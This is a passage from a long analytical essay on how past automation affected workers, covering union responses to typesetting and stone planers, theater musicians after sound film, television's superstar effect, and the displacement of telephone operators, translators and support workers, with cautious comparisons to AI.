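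Bessen's history of cotton is a reason not to rely on displacing power alone. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, a larger gain than in any of Barnett's cases, but employment still grew because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Both findings can be right, because Barnett counted only the demand that came soon enough to help workers already in a trade, while Bessen's history covers a whole industry over a century. An industry can grow for that long even if the first generation of hand workers never regain their old pay.

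### What the unions could change

Printers, stonecutters and bottle makers had some of the oldest and strongest unions in the country. Of the three, the printers' union did best. In 1888, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines were running, its convention recommended that local branches accept the machines and try to get union members the jobs running them. The following year, the union made the demand for those jobs a rule. It then gave employers reasons to agree. Branches set lower "learners' scales" for members who were still slow on the machine, and some bought or rented machines for members to practice on. Many persuaded employers to train their existing staff instead of bringing in operators from other cities.

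The union also kept apprentices off the machines, at first completely, so that displaced men could have those jobs. It mostly refused to cut the rate for hand typesetting. Its president, William Prescott, calculated that hand workers would have to take 40 to 60 percent less to compete with the machines, and that almost any unskilled job would then pay better. By 1904 machine operators earned about 20 percent more an hour than hand compositors had in 1891, and slightly more per day even though the day was shorter.

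Contemporaries disagreed about how much the union was responsible for this. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited its strength. The economist John Commons wrote in 1906 that a girl could learn the linotype in three months and that the union had kept women out. Barnett thought the printers won mainly because they were the most profitable operators. His best evidence is that non-union offices hired printers even though no rule required it, as did offices abroad. He also noted that women were only about 5 percent of machine operators in 1904, compared with about 15 percent of all printers and compositors in 1900, which he took as a sign that employers were not replacing men with lower-paid women. But the figures would look the same if the union had kept women off the machines, so they do not count against Commons. The union probably decided who got the work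 in its own offices, and the arrangement probably lasted because the machine required skill.

The stonecutters tried to stop the use of planing machines. In June 1899 the Chicago union forced the city's contractors to shut down every planer, idling machinery worth more than $100,000. The ban lasted until the building strike of 1900, when employers set up a rival union that accepted machines. The national union meanwhile forbade shipping machine-cut stone into cities without planers. This rule depended on stonecutters near the quarries turning down work to protect members elsewhere, but they often finished the stone and then said they had not known where it was going. If stonecutters at the building site refused to set it, bricklayers usually set it instead. Limits on the planers' hours worked no better, because Chicago contractors bought more planers.

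The stonecutters' union did not demand the machine jobs until 1902, when employers had already trained laborers on the planers and did not want to replace them. An earlier demand might have succeeded, but it would have saved few jobs, because there was only about one planer operator for every ten stonecutters. The union repealed its national rules in 1908. By then employers had founded a rival national union, and the two unions fought until 1913, when the older one gave up most of its claims over machinery. Opposition did work for a while in St. Louis, where the other building unions helped keep planers out from 1900 until 1915.

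The bottle blowers learned from a similar mistake by a rival union, the Flint Glass Workers. In the 1890s the Flint Glass Workers tried to make machine-made jars cost as much in labor as hand-made ones, and the owner of the machine licensed it to non-union factories. The blowers instead accepted the machines and asked for the jobs operating them. This served them well until the Owens machine, which left almost no such jobs. They then accepted cuts in their piece rates, which totaled more than a third on some bottles by 1912. Had the union refused, employers would have broken with it, because their furnaces and buildings would be nearly worthless if hand work stopped. Barnett found that the cuts had no appreciable effect on displacement.

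Barnett concluded that unions could do more for the remaining hand workers' pay than for the number of jobs. The stonecutters are his best example, since half left the trade and the pay of the rest kept up with that of the granite cutters. But he had no unorganized trade for comparison, and all his cases come from one country. Britain's hand-loom weavers had no right to bargain, and they lost most of their pay while their numbers were still growing. Forecasters should therefore not expect pay to hold up, as the stonecutters' did, in a trade without a strong union.

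## What happened to performers when performances could be recorded and broadcast?

Unlike even the Owens bottle machine, a recording can replace any number of workers for each one employed to make it. From the late 1920s, one studio orchestra could accompany a film in thousands of theaters on the same night. About half the musicians in American movie theaters lost their jobs within two years, while a few hundred others found very well-paid work in the studios. Television changed entertainers' pay in a similar way twenty years later, and its effects are easier to measure.

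### The theater owner's sums

Most of the lost jobs were fairly new. Silent films needed music, and Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, credits them with a tenfold increase in theater musicians. By 1926 about 22,000 people played in theater pits. That year Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronized a phonograph disc with the picture, and a year later Fox demonstrated a system that recorded sound on the film itself.

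Fifteen players at an average of $60 a week cost a theater $46,800 a year. Sound equipment cost $13,500 to $15,000 for a theater with 2,500 to 3,500 seats and about $9,000 for one with 750 to 1,250. Even at $15,000, the equipment cost less than 17 weeks of the orchestra's wages, although the owner also had to pay to run it.

The purchase made much less financial sense for a small theater with one pianist at $40 a week, since $9,000 would have paid her for more than four years. But audiences wanted talking pictures, and an owner who could not afford the equipment might have to close. Butsch (2001), in *American Movie Audiences of the 1930s*, finds that about 7,000 theaters, a third of the total, closed between 1928 and 1935. Most were independents in rural and working-class areas.

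Butsch lists 800 theaters with sound in 1929, 8,860 in 1930 and 13,128 in 1931. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) gives 1,300 for January 1929 but the same 13,128 two years later, about 60 percent of all theaters. None of Barnett's machines spread this fast.

Sound films spread even though the early recordings were poor. Surveys found that most people wanted talking pictures with live music, and attendance at expensive downtown theaters dropped sharply when managers fired the orchestra and cut the stage show. But in a small theater, even a bad recording could be better than a mediocre pianist on a cheap upright piano. As recordings improved, the downtown theaters also needed their orchestras less.

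The Bureau estimated the job losses from a 2 percent tax that the musicians' union collected on its members' earnings. In the fiscal year 1928–29, 19,780 theater musicians paid the tax. The number fell to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after. The Bureau put the loss at 9,885 jobs, about half the total, although subtracting its own figures gives 9,985. The count leaves out non-union players, who were common in small towns, so the full loss was probably larger. Leiter reports that the number of theater musicians later settled at around 5,000, less than a quarter of the 1926 figure.

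Contracts delayed the job losses. In August 1928 the union's president, Joseph Weber, said that only about 350 of its members' jobs had been lost. Theaters in Washington, D.C., began installing sound in December 1927, and all had it by the middle of 1930, but most of the musicians kept their jobs until a new union agreement took effect in October 1930. For almost three years, job counts in Washington would have given little sign of the coming losses.

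### Was it sound or the Depression?

The Depression began while theaters were installing sound, so some of these jobs might have disappeared anyway. But Americans bought about 80 million movie tickets a week in 1929 and 90 million in 1930. The union's count first fell, by 5,920 musicians, while audiences were still growing, so a lack of customers cannot explain that drop.

Attendance fell to 75 million a week in 1931 and 60 million in 1932, which makes the causes of the later losses harder to separate. Some theaters had kept their orchestras to accompany vaudeville (live variety acts), and the Bureau found that the slump was making them drop both the acts and the musicians. The Depression probably hastened some of the losses, but sound made them permanent, and the orchestras did not return even when attendance was back to 88 million by 1936.

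For a second study, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) chose Washington because it believed the Depression had hurt the city less than any other of its size. All the theaters there had also installed sound equipment. Of 193 regular theater musicians, 121 (63 percent) lost their jobs. Most of the remaining jobs were at the three largest theaters, which still put on stage shows and kept 61 of their 78 musicians. The city's other theaters for white audiences kept 9 of 92, and its theaters for Black audiences kept 2 of 23.

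The evidence from Britain is thinner. Hansard (1931) records 4,478 unemployed musicians that June, but the Minister of Labour could not say how many of them had lost their work to talking films.

### Where the musicians went, and who gained

The Bureau traced what had happened to 101 of the white musicians about a year after they lost their jobs.

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---:|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
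| Part-time work in music, including teaching | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Many of those who found work earned much less. Most theater players in the city had made $75 to $90 a week. A 53-year-old who had led several orchestras now got $25 from a music store and a part-time place in a band. A widowed organist went from $42.50 a week to $16 in a department store, and then to about $25 in a clothing store. She had still lost about 40 percent of her pay, the kind of loss Barnett called displacement of skill. One player who had been studying law was working as a lawyer within a week. He earned less than before but preferred his prospects.

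Symphony orchestras and film studios could hire few of the displaced musicians. In 1926 symphony managers had struggled to lure good players away from theaters, but by 1929 they had 20 applicants for every vacancy. Sound films created about 200 studio jobs at $500 a week, or at most $100,000 a week in total. The combined weekly wages of theater musicians fell by about $300,000 between 1929 and 1930 alone, so the studios replaced at most a third of that money, and they paid it to 200 people instead of more than 5,000. Hundreds of musicians traveled to Los Angeles to look for studio work, and most had to go home.

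Radio employed more people but paid most of them little. Weber estimated that 500 to 600 musicians in the country made a living from it. One Washington station increased its payments to local musicians from $3,895 in 1929 to $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But during four weeks that April, it divided $5,086 among 81 players, or about $16 a week each. Leiter thinks phonograph records had helped musicians until the 1930s by teaching more people to enjoy music, which raised demand for live performances. In the 1930s, radio stations began to play records instead of hiring bands.

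Projectionists did best among the theater workers. In Washington's white theaters, 69 licensed operators and 34 assistants had run the silent films. Sound projection required two licensed operators at a time, so the assistants, who had earned about $15 a week, became operators earning at least $40. The musicians, whose union had no arrangement for moving them into the projection booth, did not benefit. Some of the projectionists' gains did not last. *Labor Troubles*, a history of film workers in these years, reports that better equipment soon made the job more routine and that New York operators accepted a 25 percent pay cut over two years.

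Film actors had more work but less secure careers after sound arrived. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, finds that the change to sound ended many careers, among minor actors as well as stars. An actor's risk of dropping out of films was 30 to 50 percent lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only about 10 percent lower after the transition, even though studios were casting many more actors than before.

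### Why the best performers gained

A few musicians earned $500 a week while thousands lost $60 a week. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained this kind of result with what economists now call the superstar effect. When a technology lets each performer reach a larger audience, a small advantage in talent is worth much more, and the best performers take customers from the rest.

Suppose ten comedians each work in a different theater. Tickets cost $1, and each theater spends $100 a night on other costs and pays its comedian the rest. Nine of the comedians each draw 200 people a night and earn $100. The best draws 220 and earns $120.

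Now a television station opens. An ordinary comedian would attract 20,000 viewers, and advertisers pay 5 cents per viewer, so the station would take in $1,000. The best comedian would again attract 10 percent more viewers, bringing in $1,100. The station could hire an ordinary comedian for $100, so it would pay the best one up to $100 more, or $200. Her advantage is still 10 percent, but it now applies to a much larger audience. If ordinary comedians drew 200,000 viewers, the station would pay her up to $1,100.

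Some people now stay home to watch her. If the other nine theaters each sell 30 fewer tickets, their comedians' pay falls to $70. One comedian can earn $80 in another job, so he quits. If the remaining eight theaters share his audience, they sell about 191 tickets each and their comedians earn $91. The best comedian may earn two-thirds more than she did at the start, while eight others earn 9 percent less and one has left the trade.

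Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a more general version of this model. A performer with talent t at a venue of size s brings in revenue of

π(st)^(1/φ),

where π is the price of entertainment and φ measures how hard it is to serve a large audience. Television lowers φ. If talent and venue size both follow Pareto distributions, which have many small values and a few very large ones, then so does pay. The share of performers who earn more than x times the lowest pay is

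x^(−φ/(α+β)),

where α and β measure how widely talent and venue size vary.

If television lowers the exponent φ/(α+β) from 2 to 1.5, the share of performers earning more than twice the lowest pay rises from 25 to 35 percent, while the share earning more than ten times the lowest pay rises from 1 to 3.2 percent. The top therefore gains the most proportionally. The price π also falls as stars win customers, which lowers everybody's pay. Performers in the middle can lose more from the lower price than they gain from a larger audience.

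### What television did to entertainers

Early American television stations had to film most shows live and close to their antennas. A new station therefore gave local entertainers a much larger audience, while those in towns without one still performed to a few hundred people at a time. Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in 722 local labor markets. He compared changes in places that got stations with changes elsewhere.

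The government ranked places for licenses mainly by fixed characteristics such as population, which makes it less likely that this comparison merely reflects stations opening where entertainers were about to do well anyway. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped licensing for four years. Koenig found no comparable changes in the places that had been next in line for stations. He also found no change in the top pay of other well-paid workers, such as doctors and engineers, in places that did get stations.

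Where a station opened, the share of entertainers in the top 1 percent of American earners roughly doubled, from 4 to 8 percent. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The share with middling pay fell and the share with low pay rose. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent wherever people could receive a signal, including places without their own station. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

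Most of the television stars of 1950 had already been successful. Koenig looked them up in the 1940 census and found about 60 percent in the top tenth of earners. The few who owed their fame to a local station could lose it. Korla Pandit, an organist with his own show in Los Angeles, was a local favorite. After videotape arrived in 1956, producers could record a show once and broadcast it nationally. Pandit failed to become a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons. By 1970 places with early stations no longer had an unusually large share of top-earning entertainers.

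Television did much less damage to performers' employment than sound film had. One likely reason is that a soundtrack did the theater orchestra's whole job in the same building, while television comedy was only an alternative to going out to a club or theater.

### Recordings and AI models

A recording only repeats one performance, so the studios had to bring their players back for every new film. An AI model can produce a new piece on request, so it could replace the recording session too. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023), which introduced an early music model, warned that such systems may displace some workers. It left open whether composers would lose work overall, because cheaper music might lead people to commission much more of it.

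Performers can also bargain over the recordings they make. James Petrillo, a Chicago union leader who later ran the national union, argued in 1929 that musicians differed from other displaced workers because they made the recordings that replaced them. Musicians as a profession did make them, but most of those who lost their jobs had not, since a couple of hundred studio players recorded the soundtracks. His argument may fit AI better, because models are trained on the work of very many people and then compete with some of them.

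People whose work an AI developer already has hold less power than the studio musicians did, because the developer does not need them to come back. A studio needed its musicians again for the next film, and their union could tell them not to work. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the union won a royalty fund after a recording ban in the 1940s, and that the fund still pays for live music.

Even with recordings, payment depends on the contract. Some older Hollywood musicians got more than two-thirds of their income from residuals, payments for the later use of a film, according to an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *How the rise of streaming could turn Hollywood musicians into an endangered species* (2019). Their contract at the time provided no residuals for films and shows made directly for streaming. People whose work trained an AI model usually get nothing when the model produces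 something new, and it is hard to tell how much each person contributed.

Forecasters should therefore be careful about expecting AI to enrich the best lawyers or programmers the way television enriched the best entertainers. Koenig explains in the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023) that the superstar effect disappears if two mediocre performers are as good as one excellent one. The best lawyers could still gain if AI agents let them take on many more clients who specifically want them. If clients are just as happy with an agent working alone, the gains are more likely to go to the model's owner, or to the clients if competing models drive down the price.

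## What happened when skill was written into software?

When a skill was written into software, newcomers often gained, because they could do work that had once taken years to learn. Workers who already had the skill gained less or lost, and there is little evidence that anyone paid them for the use of what they knew.

### Human computers

In the 1930s a computer was a person who did calculations by hand. In 1935 Virginia Tucker, a former teacher with a mathematics degree, joined four other women in the first computer pool at Langley, a federal aeronautics laboratory (McLennan and Gainer, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, 2012).

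During the Second World War, nearly 200 young women did ballistics calculations for the project that built ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Light's *When Computers Were Women* reports that the project chose six of them to program the machine that would replace them.

Other human computers made the same move later. Dorothy Vaughan managed a department of African American women computers at Langley. When demand for hand calculation fell, she joined a division that used electronic machines and became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, the women computers became the first programmers because most of the male engineers distrusted the new machines and dismissed programming as women's work, Holland writes in an article for the History channel.

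A woman who had worked through a calculation by hand knew the steps a program needed, so her skill was still useful on the new machine, as the printer's was on the linotype. But the six programmers were only 3 percent of the nearly 200 women. These histories cover the women who became programmers, and none gives figures for what happened to the others.

### Recording a machinist

A machinist cuts metal parts on a lathe or a milling machine. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed a system, later known as record-playback, that recorded a machinist's movements while he made a part and then repeated them to make copies. The rival method, numerical control, began with a mathematical description of the part, which a programmer turned into commands for the cutting tool. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began working on it in 1949.

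With record-playback, a factory still needed a machinist to cut the first example of every new part, just as a film studio needed musicians for every new film. Numerical control let a programmer in an office prepare the tape instead. In *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble argued that record-playback was as promising as numerical control, but managers rejected it because it left skilled workers in control of production.

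Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* reports that the military spent $62 million developing numerical control, and that the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. The developers had expected programming to be trivial because they did not realize how much of what machinists knew had never been written down.

Engineers also had a reason to prefer numerical control, because a mathematical description can specify a shape no machinist could cut by hand. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows doubted that numerical control usually deskilled workers. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, wrote that the aerospace plants Noble had studied kept programmers apart from machine operators, but had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. Small job shops were the typical users, and he thought their workers were gaining skill. Fallows,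 who had reviewed Noble's book, admired the history but did not accept that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

Noble's claim about managers' motives is hard to test, but economists have measured what happened to jobs. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares industries by how heavily they relied on the kinds of tools that became computerized. Between 1970 and 2010, industries that relied on them more raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Union members escaped these losses, while other workers moved from metalworking to other manufacturing or went back to school. The study counts jobs, not skills, so Kuttner could still be right about the skills of the machinists who remained.

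### Taxi drivers and street knowledge

Satellite navigation could replace a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets. The best estimates of how established drivers fared afterward come from the spread of Uber, which combined navigation with an app for finding passengers. *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compares American metropolitan areas that Uber entered at different times. Conventional taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent after Uber arrived, relative to earnings in areas it had not yet reached.

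A local slump could have produced the same result, so Berger and colleagues also compared taxi drivers with bus, tractor and truck drivers, who did not compete with Uber. The decline in taxi drivers' earnings still appeared. The established drivers' labor supply did not change significantly, while the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50 percent on average, according to the Oxford Martin School's (2017) summary of an earlier version of the paper.

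The new drivers were more likely than traditional taxi drivers to be young, female, white and born in the United States, and to have a wage or salary from another job. The NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* also finds that people whose employers had recently made large job cuts were 23 percent more likely to start driving. The lower barrier helped them, but they added to the competition for established drivers.

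The 10 percent loss probably reflects the value of a scarce taxi license as well as the value of street knowledge. Uber got around many cities' limits on licenses, and the number of drivers generally grew more where those limits had been tight.

### Translators

Machine translation gives a better test, because it copies translators' main skill. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

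Translators might already have been struggling in the places where the app was heavily used, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many people adopt the app but should not otherwise affect translators. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same effect where translation software should not have caused one. Both methods supported the result. Demand for foreign-language skills also fell in other jobs, for all five languages they examined: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

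Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without the software. The number of translators could still have been growing, which may be why Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) found that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. At this stage, the people most harmed may have been those who would otherwise have become translators.

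Translators' pay also seemed to hold up at first. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short magazine summary of the research, reports that their wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and then recovered as they moved to harder work.

The recovery did not last. The Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of American translators has fallen markedly in the last five years. Their share of all employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, and their pay has fallen relative to other workers'. These figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the fall newer AI systems caused. But they are a reason not to treat the translators' earlier adjustment as permanent.

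### A support assistant that learned from the best workers

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A good customer-support worker, for example, may be unable to explain how she calms an angry customer. A language model trained on past conversations can pick up such habits without anyone explaining them.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Because some workers received it before others, the economists could compare people with and without it over the same period.

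With the assistant, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written.

An earlier version of the study found a 34 percent gain for novices and low-skilled workers and little effect on the most skilled. Suppose an expert solves three problems an hour and a novice solves two. If the novice improves by 34 percent and the expert does not improve, the expert's lead shrinks from 50 percent to 12 percent. An employer would then have much less reason to pay extra for experience.

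Brynjolfsson and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the practices of the better workers to other workers. They also found evidence that people learned from using it, and their English became more fluent, especially in offices outside the United States. The study measured each worker's output, so it doesn't show how many workers call centers will need.

Help of this kind may be temporary. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare it with chess, where teams of a human and a computer briefly beat either alone, until better programs made the human unnecessary. They think customer service may be going the same way. If an AI agent handled the whole conversation, there would be no novice for it to help.

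### Why one clerk's pay rose and another's fell

After computers took over much of the routine work of American accounting and inventory clerks, accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson explain the contrast with a model whose main assumptions are that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, and that a worker must be able to do every task in her job that a machine does not.

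Suppose we rank 100 people by expertise, from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest). Accounting includes adding up columns, which requires a rank of 30, and tracing errors, which requires 70. Inventory work includes stacking shelves, which anyone can do, and computing prices, which requires 50. At first, 31 people can do the accounting job and 51 can do the inventory job.

Now software takes over every task that requires a rank from 1 to 50. Accounting still requires someone who can trace errors, so the same 31 people qualify, but each gets more done because she no longer adds up columns. All 100 people can now do the inventory job, and competition pushes its pay down to the unskilled level.

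In general, a worker with expertise e can do a job whose hardest task requires φ if

φ ≤ max(e, I),

where I is the hardest task that machines can do. As I rises, pay in the job also rises, because the machines make each worker more productive. When I reaches φ, everybody qualifies and pay drops to the unskilled level. A worker's pay can therefore be rising right up to the point at which machines reach the hardest part of her job, so a forecaster should not take rising pay as a sign that a job is safe.

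This result depends on the model's assumption that when an occupation becomes more productive, buyers want enough extra output to increase the occupation's share of spending. Otherwise, accounting clerks could lose pay even though software had taken only the easy tasks.

The model also does not explain why there are fewer accounting clerks than in 1980. Taking away an easy task doesn't disqualify anyone who could already do the job, and the model predicts that accounting employment stays constant while inventory employment grows. The number of accounting clerks could have fallen because offices used to employ some people mainly to do sums, or because clerks' productivity grew faster than demand for their work.

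### How well does the explanation fit other jobs?

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official descriptions of each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018. They estimated the expertise in a task from the words used to describe it. Expert words are rare and belong to a predictable subject. For example, "elasticity" usually signals economics, while "pernicious" is also rare but could appear in a text on any subject.

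This measure of expertise is rough. It ranks dental assistants above computer scientists, and it underrates executives because their official task descriptions are vague, such as "improve efficiency". Even so, changes in measured expertise between 1980 and 2018 were correlated with changes in pay and employment in the directions Autor and Thompson expected.

| Change in an occupation | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
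|---|---:|---:|
| Required expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

These averages predict little about any single occupation. Changes in expertise on their own account for about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. The data are also too imprecise to show whether pay rose because existing workers earned more or because better-qualified people replaced them.

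A further test comes closer to showing cause and effect. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared from the descriptions were routine, compared with a sixth of those added, so Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's required expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Pay rose in occupations where they predicted an increase in expertise and fell where they predicted a decrease.

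Employment fitted the prediction only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, other office-machine operators, textile-machine operators, and lathe and milling-machine operators. The last group did the kind of work that numerical control automated, although foreign competition probably eliminated some of these jobs too. They point out that these cases conflict with their assumption that every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. A forecaster who thinks AI may take over whole jobs should include these four occupations.

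Taxi drivers fit the explanation fairly well, since software removed the need for expert knowledge, pay fell, and newcomers arrived. Translators have recently lost both pay and jobs, which looks more like an occupation losing tasks, the reverse of the second row in the table, than one that has just become easier to enter.

The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. Writing basic code, for example, is a junior programmer's main skill but a minor task for a senior programmer. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI coding tools to raise senior programmers' pay and lower entry-level pay, though entry-level employment could grow.

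The effect can also reverse over time. Amazon's inventory systems first removed the more skilled parts of warehouse work, and its robots are now taking over physical tasks. The jobs that remain could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

### Did anyone pay the experts?

Some of these workers had no obvious claim to payment, because nobody had copied their work. Navigation systems use maps and satellite signals, and would have devalued taxi drivers' knowledge even if no driver had helped to build one. The human computers followed mathematical methods that programmers could learn from other sources.

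Record-playback would have given machinists a stronger claim to payment. Each tape contained one worker's movements, so a union could have asked for a fee each time the factory used it, much as the musicians' union had already won royalties on recordings. A numerical-control tape contained a programmer's instructions, so a machinist could not claim any part of it as his own. Choosing numerical control therefore let managers avoid such claims, whether or not that was their motive.

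Translation systems learn largely from existing human translations. Clients normally paid the translators once, for the original job. Lightcast noted in 2023 that the software still relied on professional translators' work. But that reliance gives an individual translator little bargaining power when a developer can use millions of old translations by other people.

The support workers' case is the clearest example of experts training their own competition. The assistant learned what good support looked like from the best workers' conversations, yet those workers gained the least from using it. An employer usually owns the records of its employees' work, so it can train a model on those records without negotiating a new payment. If the employer also awards bonuses by rank, its best workers could lose money as their colleagues catch up.

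## How fast did displacement come, and which workers bore it?

Employers seldom paid workers for a skill that a machine or program had copied, so a worker's loss depended heavily on how much longer she could sell it. That is hard to judge from a single date because at least four periods matter: the time from an invention to its first use, the time it takes to spread from firm to firm, the time a single workplace takes to change over, and the time the whole occupation takes to shrink. AT&T finished automating its telephone exchanges 89 years after the invention of the automatic switch, yet each town's operators could lose their work in one night. In English bootmaking, hand work declined over half a century, and most of the men already in the trade stayed in it.

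### Eighty-nine years and a few minutes

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and inventors later added a telephone dial that let callers connect themselves. A few independent companies adopted the system, but AT&T, which dominated the American industry, installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last exchange to dial in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) give these dates and try to explain the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

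| Clock | Automatic switching at AT&T |
|---|---|
| Invention to first use | 30 years, from 1889 to 1919 |
| Spread across exchanges | 59 years, with 32 percent of telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940 |
| Change within one exchange | Two or three years of preparation, then a few minutes |
| Decline of the occupation | Still growing in 1930, 16 percent smaller by 1940 |

The census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The occupation grew by about a third in the 1920s because the network was growing, even though AT&T put almost a third of its telephones on dial during that decade.

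The age of telephone operators changed much more than their number. Nearly all were white, American-born women. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of these women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number over 25 rose from about 60,000 to 92,000. Longer schooling and the Depression probably kept some young women out of the job. But automation also took over the simpler local calls, leaving operators with long-distance, information and emergency calls, which required more experience.

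### Why AT&T waited

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. By 1917 the equipment had improved enough for the company's engineers to recommend it in large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent.

AT&T needed more than a good switch to replace operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Customers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to replace handsets, issue new directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new rates.

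Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block a machine that is cheaper at its own task. Suppose each of the company's activities, such as billing, combines switching with one other task. Automating either task saves α/2, and doing both in the same way, by hand or by machine, saves a further β. The cost of the activity is then

- 1 − β if people do both tasks,
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the switching,
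- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

With α = 0.20 and β = 0.15, these costs are 85, 90 and 65 cents. The company would lose money by automating only the switching, even though the machine saves 10 cents on that task. Changing everything would save money, but only if the company had enough customers to cover the cost of the new equipment.

Small telephone exchanges often had too few subscribers to justify automatic switching. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 125,000 for a town with 500 subscribers and more than a billion for a city with 45,000. Operators in a big city had to pass many calls through several switchboards, and the cost of serving each new customer kept rising, a problem small towns did not have. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest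 500.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which may have made it slower to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains much, because regulators often let the company raise its rates to pay for dial equipment. They also note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither comparison shows how quickly competing companies would have automated.

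Automation can happen much faster when a task has fewer connections to the rest of the business. A theater owner who bought sound equipment could dismiss the orchestra without changing how he sold tickets, and most American theaters had sound within about four years. The 89 years are therefore a poor base rate for automation in general.

### What happened when a town changed over

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) measured how dial telephones affected two groups of women: those already working as operators and those who reached working age later. They limited their study to 2,846 American cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all their telephones at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. They dated the changes using AT&T's records and a review of more than 26,000 newspaper pages.

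Larger cities generally changed over first, so the comparison adjusts for population. Otherwise, the timing often depended on chance or a local manager's decision. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not do so until March 1939.

After a changeover to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operating was a common first job. It made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time, but up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so many women passed through it. By one estimate, almost 14 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

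Even so, later cohorts of young women were about as likely to work as before. The changeover reduced the share of all young women who were operators by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by an estimated 0.03 points. The standard error of that estimate is 0.43 points, so it is possible, but unlikely, that employment fell by as much as operator jobs did. Many young women worked in offices and restaurants instead. Typical pay in the occupations they entered was about 1 percent lower, and almost 2 percent lower for those aged 16 to 20.

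This adjustment depended on other employers wanting to hire. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a changeover. Feigenbaum and Gross also found weaker adjustment in manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men.

Women who were already operators were harder to follow. Historians usually link census records by name, age and birthplace, so they lose track of women who change their surnames when they marry. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' pages. People building these trees often know a relative's maiden and married names, so Feigenbaum and Gross could follow about 27,500 operators for ten years, either from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940.

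They compared the operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighborhoods. They then checked whether the gap between operators and their neighbors differed in cities that had changed over. This removes the effect of a local slump that hurt all working women equally.

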